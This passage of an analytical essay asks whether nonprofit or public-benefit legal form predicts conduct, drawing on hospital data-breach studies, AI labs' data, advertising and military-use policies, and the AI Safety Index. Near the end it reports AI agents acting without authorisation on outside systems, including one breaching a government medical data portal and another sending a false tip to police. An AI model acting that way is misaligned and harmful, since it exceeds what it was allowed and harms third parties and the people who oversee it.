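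McGlave and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for other differences between hospitals, and "the rest" included government hospitals, so the gap may not reflect an advantage of nonprofits. The attacked hospitals were also more often urban and profitable, possibly because criminals choose victims who can pay. For-profit hospitals were more urban and more profitable too in McHugh and colleagues' data, so attackers might hit them more often even if their security were just as good. Attacked hospitals' computer systems were no less advanced than those of other hospitals on the measures McGlave and colleagues had.

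*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* uses yearly records for hospitals that suffered a breach and hospitals that never did, and it separates public hospitals from nonprofit ones. By its percentages, breached hospitals account for 5.5 per cent of the nonprofit records, about 10 per cent of the for-profit ones and 14 per cent of the public ones. Public hospitals have no owners who could profit from weak security, so something besides profit must explain their high share. One possible explanation is teaching status, since 61 per cent of the breached group were teaching hospitals, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

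Other research is mixed. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* (Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Angst and colleagues that found breaches more likely at for-profit hospitals, but also at smaller, non-academic and faith-based ones. Most faith-based hospitals in the United States are nonprofits. The paper's own model linked breaches to how busy a county's hospitals were and whether they included a major medical centre, but did not account for ownership.

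Breach counts also miss much of what people fear when they distrust a company with their data. American health care providers, insurers and their outside contractors reported 6,612 large breaches between October 2009 and December 2025, according to *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*. Hacking and other computer incidents made up 55 per cent, and unauthorised access or disclosure 22 per cent. The counts exclude records that a hospital lawfully sells, or shares under a contract as Crisis Text Line did. A hospital that never notices an intruder also looks better in these figures than one that detects and reports the intrusion. Dolezel and colleagues mention attackers who went undetected in one system for more than seven years.

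Nonprofits may therefore suffer fewer breaches, but nobody seems to have shown that their legal form is the reason. There is even less evidence on deliberate misuse, where the non-distribution constraint ought to matter most.

### What AI labs do with users' conversations

AI labs are data custodians, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Legal form does not closely predict how the labs treat these conversations.

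OpenAI trained its models on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, even while its investors' profits were still capped and its nonprofit board was in full control. Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it began asking users for permission with the switch already set to "on". If they left it on, Anthropic could keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation with the same Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the change. Google, an ordinary corporation, also used Gemini conversations by default. It normally kept them for 18 months, or for up to three years if a human reviewer had read them.

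The labs differ more clearly on advertising, but the differences still do not follow legal form. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they saw. People could not opt out, although Meta excluded sensitive subjects such as health and religion. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, a little over three months after removing its profit cap. It said that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects. Anthropic promised the same month to keep Claude free of ads. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, had said in January that it had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app.

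OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, but they made opposite decisions about advertising, and OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, chose to run ads. Their sources of income explain the difference better than their legal form does. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. The timing of OpenAI's decision fits the idea that removing the cap on investors' returns made it more commercial, but the cap was far too high to limit what they could gain from ordinary advertising, and OpenAI's costs were rising quickly anyway.

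The labs made similar promises about medical records. In January 2026 OpenAI added a separate health section to ChatGPT, where users could connect their records, and said it would not train its main models on what they shared there. A few days later Anthropic also let users connect their records and promised not to train on the data. American health privacy law mostly does not cover records that people give to a consumer chatbot, so these users depend on the companies' own terms.

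Courts can override a company's terms on user data whatever its legal form. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

### Safety grades by legal form

The best-known comparison of labs' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

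| Company | Legal form | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects directors | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a for-profit company | D− | D− | 0.87 |
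| xAI | Part of a for-profit company | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | For-profit company | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, took the top two places. If form were unrelated to the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 36. But the Index includes company structure among its governance indicators, so a lab can earn marks for its form alone. In governance, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The letter grades for the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same without governance, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, an ordinary corporation, almost disappears.

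The differences among ordinary for-profit companies are much larger. Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI, which is five times OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind. Experience, money and national regulation could all contribute to the larger gap, and none of them depends on who may take the profits.

The Index also rewards openness. Ten of its 37 indicators concern sharing information, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered are the five with the highest scores. Safer companies may have less to hide, or reviewers may only be able to give credit for what they can see. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still test its models well.

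The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers agreed about the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind or whether one or two harsh reviewers produced it. Some reviewers also had a public position on the labs' structures. One of the seven reviewers leads Encode, a campaign group that supported Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

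OpenAI's fall from C+ to C cannot be explained by its change of legal form either, because the winter edition came out in December 2025, after OpenAI had restructured.

### Conduct that the leading labs shared

Some of the Index's findings apply to labs of every form. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding. All four had also banned military uses of their models and then reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

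A corporate structure can help directors refuse a contract, but it doesn't let them see what a customer does under a contract they have accepted. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract by defending its limits on military use. But when journalists asked Dario Amodei about his company's possible part in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use had not crossed Anthropic's limits, because a human made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards for military use.

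In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had acted without authorisation on other organisations' systems. None of the legal forms prevented this, and the public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not clearly quicker to report it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Meta and Google confirmed their cases in August and September.

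These dates are a poor measure of honesty because the delays include the time a lab took to notice what its model had done. A fair comparison would start when someone at the lab first knew, which outsiders can rarely find out. The number of cases is no better. A lab that searches its records thoroughly and publishes everything will appear to have more incidents than one that does not look, just as a hospital with good intrusion detection will report more breaches.

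### Why a few labs cannot settle the question

The hospital studies needed data on millions of patients to find a gap of a few per cent. A comparison of nine companies, of which two are PBCs and none is a pure nonprofit, could detect only a very large effect of legal form, and even that would be hard to separate from the effects of the companies' other differences.

Founders choose their company's legal form, and the beliefs behind that choice may also affect how they run it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety. They might have published detailed safety tests and refused the Pentagon's terms at an ordinary corporation too, in which case their beliefs would explain both the PBC form and the conduct. Nursing home researchers could use patients' distance from a home as something close to random assignment, but nobody has found an equivalent for AI labs.

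Comparing a lab with its own past avoids differences between founders but raises other problems. OpenAI has operated under three legal forms since 2015, but over the same years it grew from a small research group into one of the world's most valuable companies. An outsider can't tell whether a decision in 2026 reflects the new form, the larger business or stronger competition. The old form also affects conduct for a while afterwards, because the people it attracted stay and their promises remain on record.

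Labs also influence one another. Ronald and colleagues note that for-profit nursing homes tend to give better care where public and nonprofit homes dominate, perhaps because those homes raise the standard everyone expects. If Anthropic's published safety framework led Google to write a better one, Anthropic's structure may have done some good that a comparison of the two companies would not show. A nonprofit surrounded by commercial rivals may also start to behave like them, as Ronald and colleagues report of some nonprofit homes in mainly for-profit markets.

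### The case for each answer

The best evidence that legal form has mattered comes from OpenAI. Because a charity controlled it, two attorneys general could demand conditions before it restructured, including a committee of the OpenAI Foundation with the power to halt a release. xAI, by contrast, gave up its benefit status without having to bargain with anyone. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body, if any, can stop a release independently of the company's executives. They also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override its internal safety advisers. That ability makes the Foundation's committee more important, because the committee does not answer to those leaders.

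On the other side, the labs' behaviour has mostly followed their commercial position. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but had to take him back within days. Labs with different structures retreated from the same pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about advertising and the Pentagon despite sharing a legal form. Someone who knew each lab's customers, rivals and leaders could have predicted most of this without knowing its legal form.

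That argument is persuasive about PBC status, which lets directors put the public first but hardly ever forces them to. It is less persuasive about nonprofit control, because the power to stop a release may matter only in the rare case when management wants to go ahead and should not. The Foundation's committee has requested two delays, which shows that it is willing to act. But its chair says OpenAI's managers did not object, so nobody yet knows whether the committee would prevail if they did.
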